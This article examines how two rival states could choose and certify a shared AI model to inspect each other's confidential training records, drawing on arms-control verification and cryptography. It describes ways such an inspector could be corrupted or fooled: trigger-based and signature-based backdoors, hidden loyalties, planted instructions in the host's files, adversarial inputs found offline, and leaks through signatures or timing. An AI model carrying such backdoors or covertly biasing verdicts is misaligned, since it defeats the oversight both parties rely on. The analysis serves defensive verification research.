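# Choosing and certifying one AI inspector that rival parties both trust

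## What is a shared AI inspector, and why would rivals want one?

A shared AI inspector is a single AI model that two rival parties both allow to read their confidential records. It examines the records of one party, the host, and gives the other, the inspecting party, a short verdict on whether the host has followed an agreed rule. The rivals take turns as host. The idea is part of verification, the work of checking that parties to an agreement do what they promised. So far, it exists only as a handful of proposals and prototypes.

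Verifying that a rival is complying with an agreement has long been difficult because the evidence often contains what that state or company most wants to hide. In AI, this means models, data and code, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says any inspection should protect from theft. The paper also notes that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since it could fall behind. An agreement can therefore fail if inspectors see too little to confirm compliance or enough to expose secrets.

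Arms control has traditionally relied on human inspectors, who notice and remember a great deal. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with computer code, which engineers can design to remember and transmit nothing beyond what the job requires. An AI model shares this advantage, since it can read every file in an archive and release one word, and its operators can then wipe the machine. Harack also claims that all parties can inspect code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose. That is true of ordinary programs of modest size, but not of a large AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote. Most of the difficulty in choosing a shared inspector comes from this difference.

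### Two states, one rule, three verdicts

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to limit certain AI training runs. Neither will start a run above an agreed size without declaring it, and neither will train a model for any purpose on a prohibited list, such as designing biological weapons. To check this, someone has to read the records each side's developers keep: logs of how many chips ran for how long, training code, descriptions of the data, and engineers' messages explaining what a run is for. An ordinary program can add up the chip-hours but cannot tell whether a run with an innocuous name was actually a forbidden one, so the two states want a model that can understand text and code.

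An inspection of A would go roughly as follows. A's engineers first freeze the set of records so that nobody can alter them during the inspection. A sealed computer then loads the inspector and a question that both states approved in advance. The inspector searches and reads for as long as it needs, and a simple filter lets through only one of three verdicts: "violation", "no violation found" or "cannot tell". The operators erase everything else, including the inspector's working notes. A month later, the same inspector reads B's records with the same question. "Cannot tell" is an option because the state being inspected can supply records too muddled to judge. The two states would have to agree beforehand on what to do in that case, perhaps hold a second inspection with fuller records.

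Such an inspector can do only part of verification. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre. A model that reads A's records can help check what A has declared. B would still need its intelligence services, whistleblowers or interviews with A's staff to find a data centre that A never mentioned.

### What the two states would have to accept

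A and B must agree on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, then run a training program that feeds the network many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the outputs, rather than writing the weights themselves. The result is a file of weights. If the developer publishes this file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can copy, run and study it. Outsiders can only send inputs to a closed-weight model and receive its outputs, because the developer keeps the file. The two states certify their inspector by formally accepting one fixed set of weights.

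Whoever controls the training can also plant hidden behaviour in the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, A could plant a backdoor that changes "violation" to "no violation found" when a comment line in A's own logs contains an odd string. The model would work correctly on every file without the string. A hidden loyalty makes the model favour one party wherever the evidence is ambiguous, without needing an exact trigger. A has the same fears about a model trained by B.

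Cryptography helps with some of this. A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives an entirely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. If A and B both record the hash of the inspector's weights, neither can later swap the file unnoticed. A bare hash does not always hide what is in the file, however, because an outsider who can guess the contents can hash each guess and compare. A party that wants secrecy as well joins a long random number *r* to the file *m* and publishes

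*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The value *c* is a commitment. It gives outsiders no practical way to learn *m*, but when the party later discloses *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* and confirm that the file is the original one. A commitment settles which model the two sides are talking about. It has no bearing on whether the model is honest, since a model with a backdoor has as good a hash as any other.

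A zero-knowledge proof convinces B that a statement about A's hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A could use one to prove that the chip-hours in a committed log add up to less than the limit. The prover has to express the statement as a sequence of arithmetic steps, and more steps take more computation. Nobody knows how to express "these messages describe no forbidden purpose" in that form, so the proposals below use a model.

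A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. When a program starts there, the chip hashes the loaded code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This process, called attestation, lets a remote party check which code is running. The chip also hides the data from the machine's owner. Harack thinks the commercial versions, sold as confidential computing, are probably good enough for commercial AI work, but doubts that they would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them. Even if the chip were unbreakable, attestation would show only which program ran, and A and B would still have to decide whether to trust that program.

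### Proposals and prototypes

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed a puzzle about two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. In general, *n* parties hold private inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want to compute *y* = F(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) correctly, without any party learning more about the others' inputs beyond what *y* reveals. Cryptographers solve this with secure multi-party computation, in which the parties exchange encrypted messages. The method has mathematical guarantees, but F must be an exact function, and a complicated F requires too much computation to be practical.

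In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose letting a capable AI model compute F instead. They call this arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the output either "first" or "second". In an example closer to states A and B, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores user data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code private. Both approve a model and a prompt, and the model reads the code and the database but can output only "yes" or "no".

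The environment has to meet three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. The paths by which information enters and leaves must be fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify them. And the model must be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues think all three are only partly achievable today. For instance, the trusted execution features of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not ensure statelessness without burdensome practices such as switching the machine off and on. To illustrate what full assurance might look like, the researchers imagine an open model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprints, then run it with volatile memory inside a cage that blocks radio signals.

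The parties give up proof. Human language is too loose for anyone to map a question such as "was this run forbidden?" exactly onto a function F, so no answer can be proved correct. Shumailov and colleagues also ran a small test. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed three-colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. The model was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it recognised only 14% of all the valid ones. Those figures are a poor guide to models of late 2026. The model also wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, and that finding is probably a better guide to newer models. It would be better for A and B to use ordinary code for the chip-hours and keep the model for questions that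 code cannot express.

Rowstron, who works at ARIA, a British government research agency, later built and tested a system of this kind in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026). It has three programs. A verifier acts for the inspecting party, a prover acts for the host, and an auditor between them is meant to run in a trusted execution environment. The verifier breaks a broad question into small ones, and the auditor answers each with true, false, unsure or error. A cap on the number of questions limits how much the inspecting party can piece together from the answers.

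Before the audit begins, the prover hashes every file and signs the list. The auditor can then list files, read a file or search the collection. It hashes each file again on arrival and stops the audit if the value differs from the list, so the host cannot rewrite a file once it sees where the questions are heading. The prover and the auditor also keep a running record of their exchange,

H₀ = H(hash of the file list ‖ session ticket), H*ᵢ* = H(H*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *qᵢ* ‖ *aᵢ*),

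where the session ticket holds the host's limits for the session, *qᵢ* is the auditor's *i*-th request and *aᵢ* the reply. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can drop or reorder a step without changing the last value, which both programs sign.

A host could still plant text in its files that instructs the model to approve them. Rowstron accepts that such an attack may succeed and relies on the signed record to expose it later, in court if necessary. That remedy is weak between A and B. Both sides receive the full record, but the auditor encrypts it under the host's key, so the inspecting party cannot read it unless the host unlocks it, and no court could reliably compel a rival state to do that.

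For the trial, Rowstron took 21 computer-science papers with published code and treated the code as secret. Given the right paper, the system concluded that 18 of the codebases implemented what their paper described, two did so partly and one did not. Rowstron inspected the three exceptions himself, and the system's verdicts looked correct. As a control, he paired each codebase with a wrong paper chosen at random from the same set. The system answered "no" in all 21 cases, both on whether the code implemented the paper and on whether the paper's results came from the code, so it was not simply approving whatever it saw.

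The system did worse on the vaguer questions, which were whether code is complete, whether it is of production quality and whether its cryptography is correct. The answers should not depend on which paper comes with the code, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron gives a figure of under 20%, which fits only if the total includes the 42 answers about the papers. Rowstron also had a coding assistant, Gemini CLI, go through the same code with full access. It disagreed with 11 of the 105 original answers, all of them on the vaguer questions. In one case the system had called a codebase complete, but the assistant found that its source files were empty skeletons. For A and B, the results on the vaguer questions are more worrying than those on the papers, because "was the purpose of this run forbidden?" looks more like a question about quality than a comparison between a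 paper and its code.

The trial also did not meet the conditions that rivals would need. Rowstron emulated the trusted hardware, and the auditor program called Gemini 3 Pro Preview remotely to make the judgements. Attestation would have covered an 86-megabyte package containing the auditor's code and prompts, but not the model, so both parties would have had to trust the company running it. Rowstron's design allows for a small open-weight model inside the hardware instead, but its reasoning would be weaker.

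Auditor in a box, an open-source prototype from 2026, takes that second route and runs on real trusted hardware. An open-weight model carries out a plan that both parties have signed. The plan lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs, and each step is either ordinary code or a prompt to a named open model. In one example, the first step checks that the inspecting party's question falls within an agreed policy, the model then answers it, and further checks screen the answer before anything leaves the box. A party that the model wrongly flags can appeal by submitting more evidence or a follow-up question, which the box also evaluates under signed prompts. The prototype runs example plans from end to end. Its developers assume that the model classifies faithfully on familiar kinds of data, and they concede that either party can test text on its own identical copy of the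 model until it finds some that fools the model.

Institutions have already tried related techniques. Harack reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. This was an easier case than A and B's, because the participants wanted the exercise to succeed.

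All three inspector designs start from a model that both sides already trust. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the model and cleared it of known vulnerabilities and backdoors. Rowstron describes the auditor as the only entity that both other parties trust. Auditor in a box starts with the parties naming an open model. A company and its regulator can perhaps accept this, since a well-known model from a third firm has no obvious stake in their dispute. A and B are in a different position because each has the means and the motive to corrupt whatever model they choose, and each knows this about the other.

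### One model for both sides

The main reason to share a model is fairness. If A's model inspected B and B's model inspected A, each state would suspect the other's model of being too strict, and every contested verdict would become an argument about whose model was better. A shared model applies the same interpretation of the rule to both states, so a state that pushed for a stricter interpretation would also be held to it when it was inspected. Sharing also reduces the work, because the parties have only one set of weights to test and one certification to repeat when they replace the model. Even without tampering, though, a shared model will judge the two states unequally if it reads the language of A's engineers better than that of B's.

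Sharing an inspector also makes any flaw in it more useful to a party that knows about it. If only A knows about a weakness, A can exploit it at every site and in every inspection of A, while B sees only clean verdicts. Shumailov and colleagues describe a version of this that requires no tampering, in which adversaries use an open model to construct misleading inputs efficiently and offline. Both rivals can do this, and the advantage goes to whichever searches harder. Closed weights would remove the opportunity, but someone would have to hold them, and a state that did not hold them could not study the model used to inspect it. Using several inspectors with an agreement rule would spread the risk, but each inspector would need vetting.

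The host, like the inspecting party, needs to trust the model, even though the inspection is meant to reveal only one of three possible verdicts. A false "violation" verdict could bring sanctions or end the agreement. A rigged model could also leak information through the verdict, for example by reporting a violation whenever the host's files mention a technique the other side wants to know about. Since A and B take turns as host, each needs to trust the model in both roles.

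### Where the United States and China stand

Harack has the United States and China in mind as the rivals, and as of early December 2026 they had announced no agreement that provides for an AI inspector. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but it was unclear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026).

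The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to a Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained a week later how this would work. None of these accounts mentions inspections or an exchange of records, although outsiders can hardly check from a distance who takes part in a military decision.

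Researchers have gone further than the governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a paper on the possibilities and limits of US-China cooperation on verification (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The politics are less encouraging. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the unfinished business is mostly about tariffs.

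## What must each side be sure of before accepting the inspector?

Before states A and B agree to act on an inspector's verdicts, each has to believe five things about it. The model that runs is the one they agreed on (identity). It reports violations that happened and does not invent others (competence). It applies the same standard to both states (impartiality). It reveals nothing about the host except the verdict (containment). Neither state can make it err on demand (robustness). "Trusting the model" usually means believing all five, but a model can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth, and the failure does not always harm the same state.

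### Who loses when a claim is false

If one state swaps in a different model, the other state is harmed. When A is the host, the inspection computer is probably on A's territory, so A has the better opportunity to make the swap, and B would then receive verdicts from a model it had never tested. B also has an opportunity if it supplies the computer.

An incompetent inspector can hurt either state. A missed violation hurts B, the inspecting party, which keeps honoring an agreement that A has broken. A false alarm hurts A, the host. Too many verdicts of "cannot tell" hurt both, since B learns nothing and an honest A has no way to clear its name.

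An average detection rate can hide partiality. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of B's violations and 60% of A's. A tester who used equal numbers of violations from each state would measure an average of 75% and might accept it. B would then be at a disadvantage both when it is inspected and when it relies on the inspector to catch A. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists limiting partiality among the pressures that shaped nuclear verification, along with protecting secrets and holding down costs.

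A leak harms the host directly, but the fear of a leak can harm the inspecting party too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the example of Saddam Hussein. He kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers, which could use the knowledge to attack his regime.

Competence is how well the model judges the files that turn up in ordinary inspections, while robustness is how well it judges files that an opponent has chosen. A model might judge 99% of ordinary files correctly and still fail every time on one that A found after a million attempts on its own copy of the model. That failure would harm B, but B can attack as well. The inspected records include engineers' messages, and anyone can message an engineer. If B knows a phrase that tips the model towards "violation",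 it can email that phrase to one of A's engineers, and A will face a false accusation. A could leave outside mail out of the records, but B would object that orders and contracts also arrive that way.

### Authentication and certification

Arms-control specialists have older names for much of this, developed for instruments that check a nuclear warhead without showing the inspector its design. Authentication is how the inspecting party gains confidence that an instrument is genuine and reports accurately. Certification, in its arms-control sense, is how the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe to use and reveals no secrets. According to Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the inspecting party fears a hidden trapdoor that would make the instrument accept a fake warhead, while the host fears a side channel, an unintended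 path by which secrets get out.

According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, the inspecting party needs assurance that the equipment is assembled as designed, functions as designed and has no hidden features that let forbidden material pass. For an AI inspector, these correspond to identity, competence and robustness against the host. Containment falls under certification rather than authentication. Impartiality doesn't obviously fit under either, probably because plutonium emits the same gamma rays whoever owns it, but a model that reads engineers' messages in two languages could favour one side much more easily.

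A and B take turns as host, so each has to do both jobs. A must authenticate the inspector because A will rely on its verdicts about B, and must certify it in the narrow sense because A will open its own archive to the inspector. The two states can certify the model in the broader sense of formally accepting it only after both have done this.

In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, observe that the host demands total confidence in certification, while the inspecting party has to settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They think taking turns as host makes the parties fairer to each other, because a host that abuses its position knows it will soon be the inspecting party. Either party can also veto the design, which helps offset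 the imbalance.

This works well for choices that affect every host alike. A has little reason to insist on asking B 400 questions if B may then ask A 400. But it doesn't protect B from a backdoor that only A can use, because A keeps that advantage in either role. And if A's developers are two years ahead, the same leak harms A more than B. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement. They set aside the case where one is not, which is the case A and B worry about most.

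Weights are easier to handle than physical instruments in one respect. Both parties want to be the last to examine the equipment privately before an inspection, which is impossible with a single physical device. With weights, each state can test its own copy of the file for as long as it likes, and a matching hash then shows that the inspection computer holds the same file. The computer itself is still a physical device, so the two states cannot ignore the problem. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, told an arms-control meeting in Beijing that authentication and certification apply to the whole system and not only to the hardware.

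Weights are much worse in another respect. MacArthur and colleagues would forbid either party to add a "black box", any element that the other does not fully understand. Every large neural network would break that rule, because not even the state that trained it fully understands it.

### How much can a short answer reveal?

Containment is the claim that A and B can come closest to proving, because it need not depend on the model. If a simple filter lets out only a few possible answers, even a thoroughly corrupt model cannot tell the inspecting party more than those answers can encode. The unit is the bit. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among four answers carries at most two. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions per session, each with four possible answers, so that

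*I* ≤ *K* × log₂ *n* = 40 × log₂ 4 = 40 × 2 = 80 bits,

where *I* is the information about the host's records that reaches the inspecting party, *K* is the number of questions and *n* the number of possible answers. A single inspection with A and B's three verdicts would release at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

A model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits, so extracting it at 80 bits per session would take 200 million sessions. Rowstron also considers a 256-bit encryption key safe, which is true for one session, but four sessions can release 320 bits. A host that expects repeated inspections should limit the total number of bits released over the life of the agreement, or at least change its keys between visits.

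The bound limits how much information can escape, but some valuable secrets are very short. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so 49 yes-or-no answers can identify any one square metre of it. This matters because, as Harack and colleagues note, armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all those chips are. A single yes-or-no answer can reveal whether A's developers have adopted a particular training technique.

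A false accusation can reveal that single bit if the model is rigged to report a violation only when the host uses the technique. A reader commenting on *Auditor in a box*, the post that introduced the prototype of that name, pointed out that this works even if the host clears its name on appeal, because the inspecting party already has its answer by then. The reader thought the leak might be acceptable, since only a few bits escape even in the worst case, but A might disagree if the technique took years to develop.

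Appeals can increase the leak. The prototype's developers propose a public ledger in which a model inside the box summarises each successful appeal in a few words, for example "Corrected a misspelled name." A four-word summary drawn from a thousand-word vocabulary can carry about 40 bits, far more than the verdict under appeal.

The bound also fails if anything besides the answer leaves the computer. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells a Cold War example. The United States planned to shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union would never know which silos to attack. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-designed cryptographic module would add a checksum to prove the report genuine. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, realised that the module could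 hide the silo's location in the checksum. One reader questioned Simmons's account of the treaty, and ScienceBlogs could not reconstruct his method, but the danger is real. Cryptographers now call such a hidden path a subliminal channel. An AI inspector would presumably sign its verdicts, and common digital signatures have room for a couple of hundred hidden bits.

The timing of answers can also leak information. If the inspecting party could distinguish a thousand different delays before an answer, each answer would carry about ten extra bits, and a session of 40 questions about 400. Rowstron proposes releasing every answer after the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but he did not build this into his prototype.

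### How much assurance is enough?

The other claims depend more heavily on the model, and A and B will not reach certainty about them. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that states have asked for more or less assurance depending on what a secret violation could do to them. States spent decades working out how to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention before they agreed to it. Yet they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems, but an earlier system concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite it.

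Cryptographers define "enough" more exactly, by specifying the opponent a protocol must withstand. Traditionally, that opponent is either semi-honest, meaning it follows the rules but studies everything it sees, or malicious, meaning it will do anything. Protocols designed for semi-honest opponents are efficient but offer weak protection, and the stronger protocols needed against malicious ones are often too inefficient to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, adds a third opponent between these two. This covert adversary is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which Aumann and Lindell think describes many political and diplomatic settings.

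Their protocols have a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other picks one at random to open and check. A cheater who has tampered with one copy has an even chance of being caught, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. A cheater who escapes detection may learn the other side's secrets or bias the result.

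Whether the risk is large enough depends on the stakes. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applies the idea to rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* is what the cheater loses on detection and *G* is what it expects to gain.

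Suppose a forbidden training run is worth 10 to A, in whatever units A uses, and A would lose 50 through sanctions and the end of the agreement if the run were detected. To deter A, the inspector must catch such a run more than 20% of the time. If it catches 80%, A's expected loss is 40, four times the gain. The condition is a little stricter than necessary because it assumes that A keeps the gain even after detection. If B could force A to give up the results of the run, A would compare (1 − *p*) × *G* with *p* × *L*, and the threshold would drop to *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 17%.

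On these figures, A and B could manage with a mediocre inspector. But *p* is the chance of catching the violation that A would actually attempt, and A will not choose one at random. Cankaya warns that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the system and use only those that prove reliable. If A has found a file that fools its own copy of the model every time, *p* may be close to zero however well the model did in testing. Twelve inspections, each with a 20% chance of detection, would together catch A 93% of the time if they were independent, but repeating the inspection does not help if every inspection has the same blind spot.

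The same inspector may also deter one state but not the other. If B is behind in AI and a forbidden run would be worth 45 to it, B will comply only if the chance of detection exceeds 90%. The inspector that catches 80% of violations would therefore deter A but not B, even though it treats them identically.

### When the threat of detection is not enough

If the forbidden run instead gave A a lasting military lead worth 500, even certain detection would mean a penalty of only 50. B could threaten a heavier penalty, but the larger A's lead, the more easily A may be able to ignore it. B therefore needs a verdict early enough to stop the run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and how often they have to inspect depends partly on break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. An AI inspector that reads A's logs every three months might not discover a two-month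 run until after it has finished.

Even a modest penalty requires somebody willing to impose it. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that states have tended not to demand special inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. It recommends that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation first. B would still have to decide what to do about the verdict.

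That decision is harder if the violation could pass as an accident. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch may be caused by an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case. A model's verdict is even easier to dispute. If 20 of 1,000 inspections involve a real violation, an inspector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly accuses an honest host 5% of the time would raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. Only about a quarter of its accusations would be true. If B then imposed the penalty after only one accusation in four, A's expected loss from cheating would fall from 40 to 10, which is no more than it stands to gain.

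B could instead punish every accusation, but an honest host would then risk sanctions 5% of the time it was inspected, and might well leave the agreement. Cankaya expects an agreement on those terms to collapse quickly. He wants the parties to learn from testing which false alarms are typical, and to agree in advance on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last. The series would end in a finding of either error or malice. He leaves open what procedure would satisfy both sides. Each further disclosure would also reveal some of what containment was meant to keep secret.

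B may also need to convince other governments, particularly if it wants them to join in sanctions. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling out cheaters* adds a certificate that the victim can publish without revealing its own data, and that a malicious party cannot forge to frame an innocent one. The paper argues that even a small deterrence factor should then be enough, because detection is so likely to lead to public exposure. For an AI inspector, such a certificate could show that A had broken the protocol, perhaps by altering a file after committing to it. It could not show that A had deliberately written a misleading engineer's note, because A would not have broken the protocol by handing the note over.

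## Why can neither side settle the matter by examining the weights?

Suppose A has trained the candidate inspector and gives B all the weights. B can run the model on any input, record every intermediate value, change individual weights to see what happens, and train the model further. If the inspector were an ordinary program, B's engineers could look for an instruction that approves any log containing a certain string.

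A neural network contains no such instruction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes them on. If training has taught the network to approve logs with a certain string, that rule may involve millions of weights, most of which also have other functions. B can check every multiplication and still not know what rules they implement together.

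Testing more inputs doesn't help much, because there are too many. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a computer testing a billion a second would take about 600 billion years to try them all.

B could look inside the model instead. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise a property such as deceit from the model's intermediate values, but a probe usually needs examples of the behaviour, and B has none. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break the intermediate values into thousands of features that people can try to name, but someone still has to notice the feature that matters. B could also retrain the model on its own data to try to remove a backdoor. However, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites experiments in which backdoors survived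 safety training, and in which training against attacks could hide a backdoor rather than remove it.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

Unlike the evidence above, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a better auditor would fail, for certain models and certain kinds of access.

One construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret key that turns a message *m* into a signature, and publishes a second key with which anyone can check that the signature belongs to *m*. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature. A takes any classifier *h*, treats each input as a message *m* followed by some remaining text *z*, and adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier:

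*h̃*(*m*, *z*) = the answer A wants, if *z* is a valid signature of *m*; otherwise *h*(*m*, *z*).

Training logs are full of checksums and run identifiers that look random. A could sign an incriminating log, put the signature where a checksum would normally go, and receive "no violation found". If B's tests found an input on which *h̃* and *h* disagreed, B would have forged a signature. Testing therefore fails as long as the signature scheme is secure. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. B also can't learn to produce valid signatures from examples, because a signature on one log is useless on another.

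This theorem covers an auditor who can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. They showed that some signature checks fit into a four-layer network, so the addition could be small, but B might still notice it. B would not be able to find an input that triggers the check, but finding the check itself is reason enough to refuse the model.

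Retraining might not remove the check either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that A can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. However, B could discover this resistance to training in an afternoon, and it would be strange for an honest inspector to have it.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

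Their other construction survives full inspection. It applies to a simple kind of model called random Fourier features, which classifies an input *x*, a list of numbers, by computing

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ).

Here each *gᵢ* is a random list of the same length as *x*, ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and *bᵢ* is a random offset. Training sets only the weights *wᵢ*, so the *gᵢ* stay as they were drawn.

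An honest trainer draws each *gᵢ* from the ordinary bell curve. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list *s* and draws the *gᵢ* so that ⟨*gᵢ*, *s*⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, which reverses the verdict.

To detect this, B would have to tell the doctored *gᵢ* from honest ones. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Even if B has the weights, the training data and the random numbers, rerunning the training won't expose the cheating. B will get exactly A's weights, because A followed the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheated only when drawing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues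 built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of another common type, relying on a different hard problem.

Unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees one doctored input beside the original can subtract them and recover *s*. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out that the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without *s* can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well. This should not reassure B, because it means that anyone can fool the inspector, which is no better for B than if only A could.

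### How far the proofs reach towards language models

Neither full-access construction covers a language model, the kind of network that would read A's logs. In the 2022 models the first layer stays random, so the distribution of honest weights is known. Nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for a trained language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives this as a reason the proof does not carry over to pre-trained models.

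Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to networks of any depth, on three conditions. The first layer must be a frozen random table that compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The dishonest trainer again changes only how it draws the random first layer. This gives it a secret list *z* that it can add to any input to produce a distant input while barely changing the model's output.

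Even with unlimited computing power, no test can tell the doctored model from an honest one with an advantage of more than about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed a million numbers into a hundred, this limit would be about 1%. Honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. So even if B found a pair, that wouldn't prove A had cheated. The theorem applies to models with a frozen random first layer. Ordinary language models don't have one, but A might propose a design that does.

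One earlier result does apply to language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so thoroughly that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique is far from practical, and even the "honest" models in the proof must contain scrambled circuits. B could therefore refuse any model built that way.

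An attacker may be able to hide a backdoor without a proof that it is undetectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern image classifiers that, in the paper's experiments, defeated defences based on examining the weights. The paper proves undetectability only for an idealised case and says that a full proof would need the same missing description of trained weights. For language models, then, nobody has shown either that a practical backdoor is impossible to detect or that B could detect one.

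### Do the cryptographic results of 2026 weaken the proofs?

Except in the statistical result, "undetectable" here means undetectable unless someone solves a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. AI systems made several advances on such problems in the autumn of 2026, so B might hope that the theorems no longer apply.

The closest case is a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, which Anthropic published on 30 November. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that unstructured ones lack and that make encryption more efficient (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). A panel of cryptographers saw the results before publication (Martin 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Its statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*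 (2026), reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and says that other findings in the same collection strengthen the case for them. The random-feature backdoor depends on unstructured lattices, so the assumption behind it is, if anything, better supported than before.

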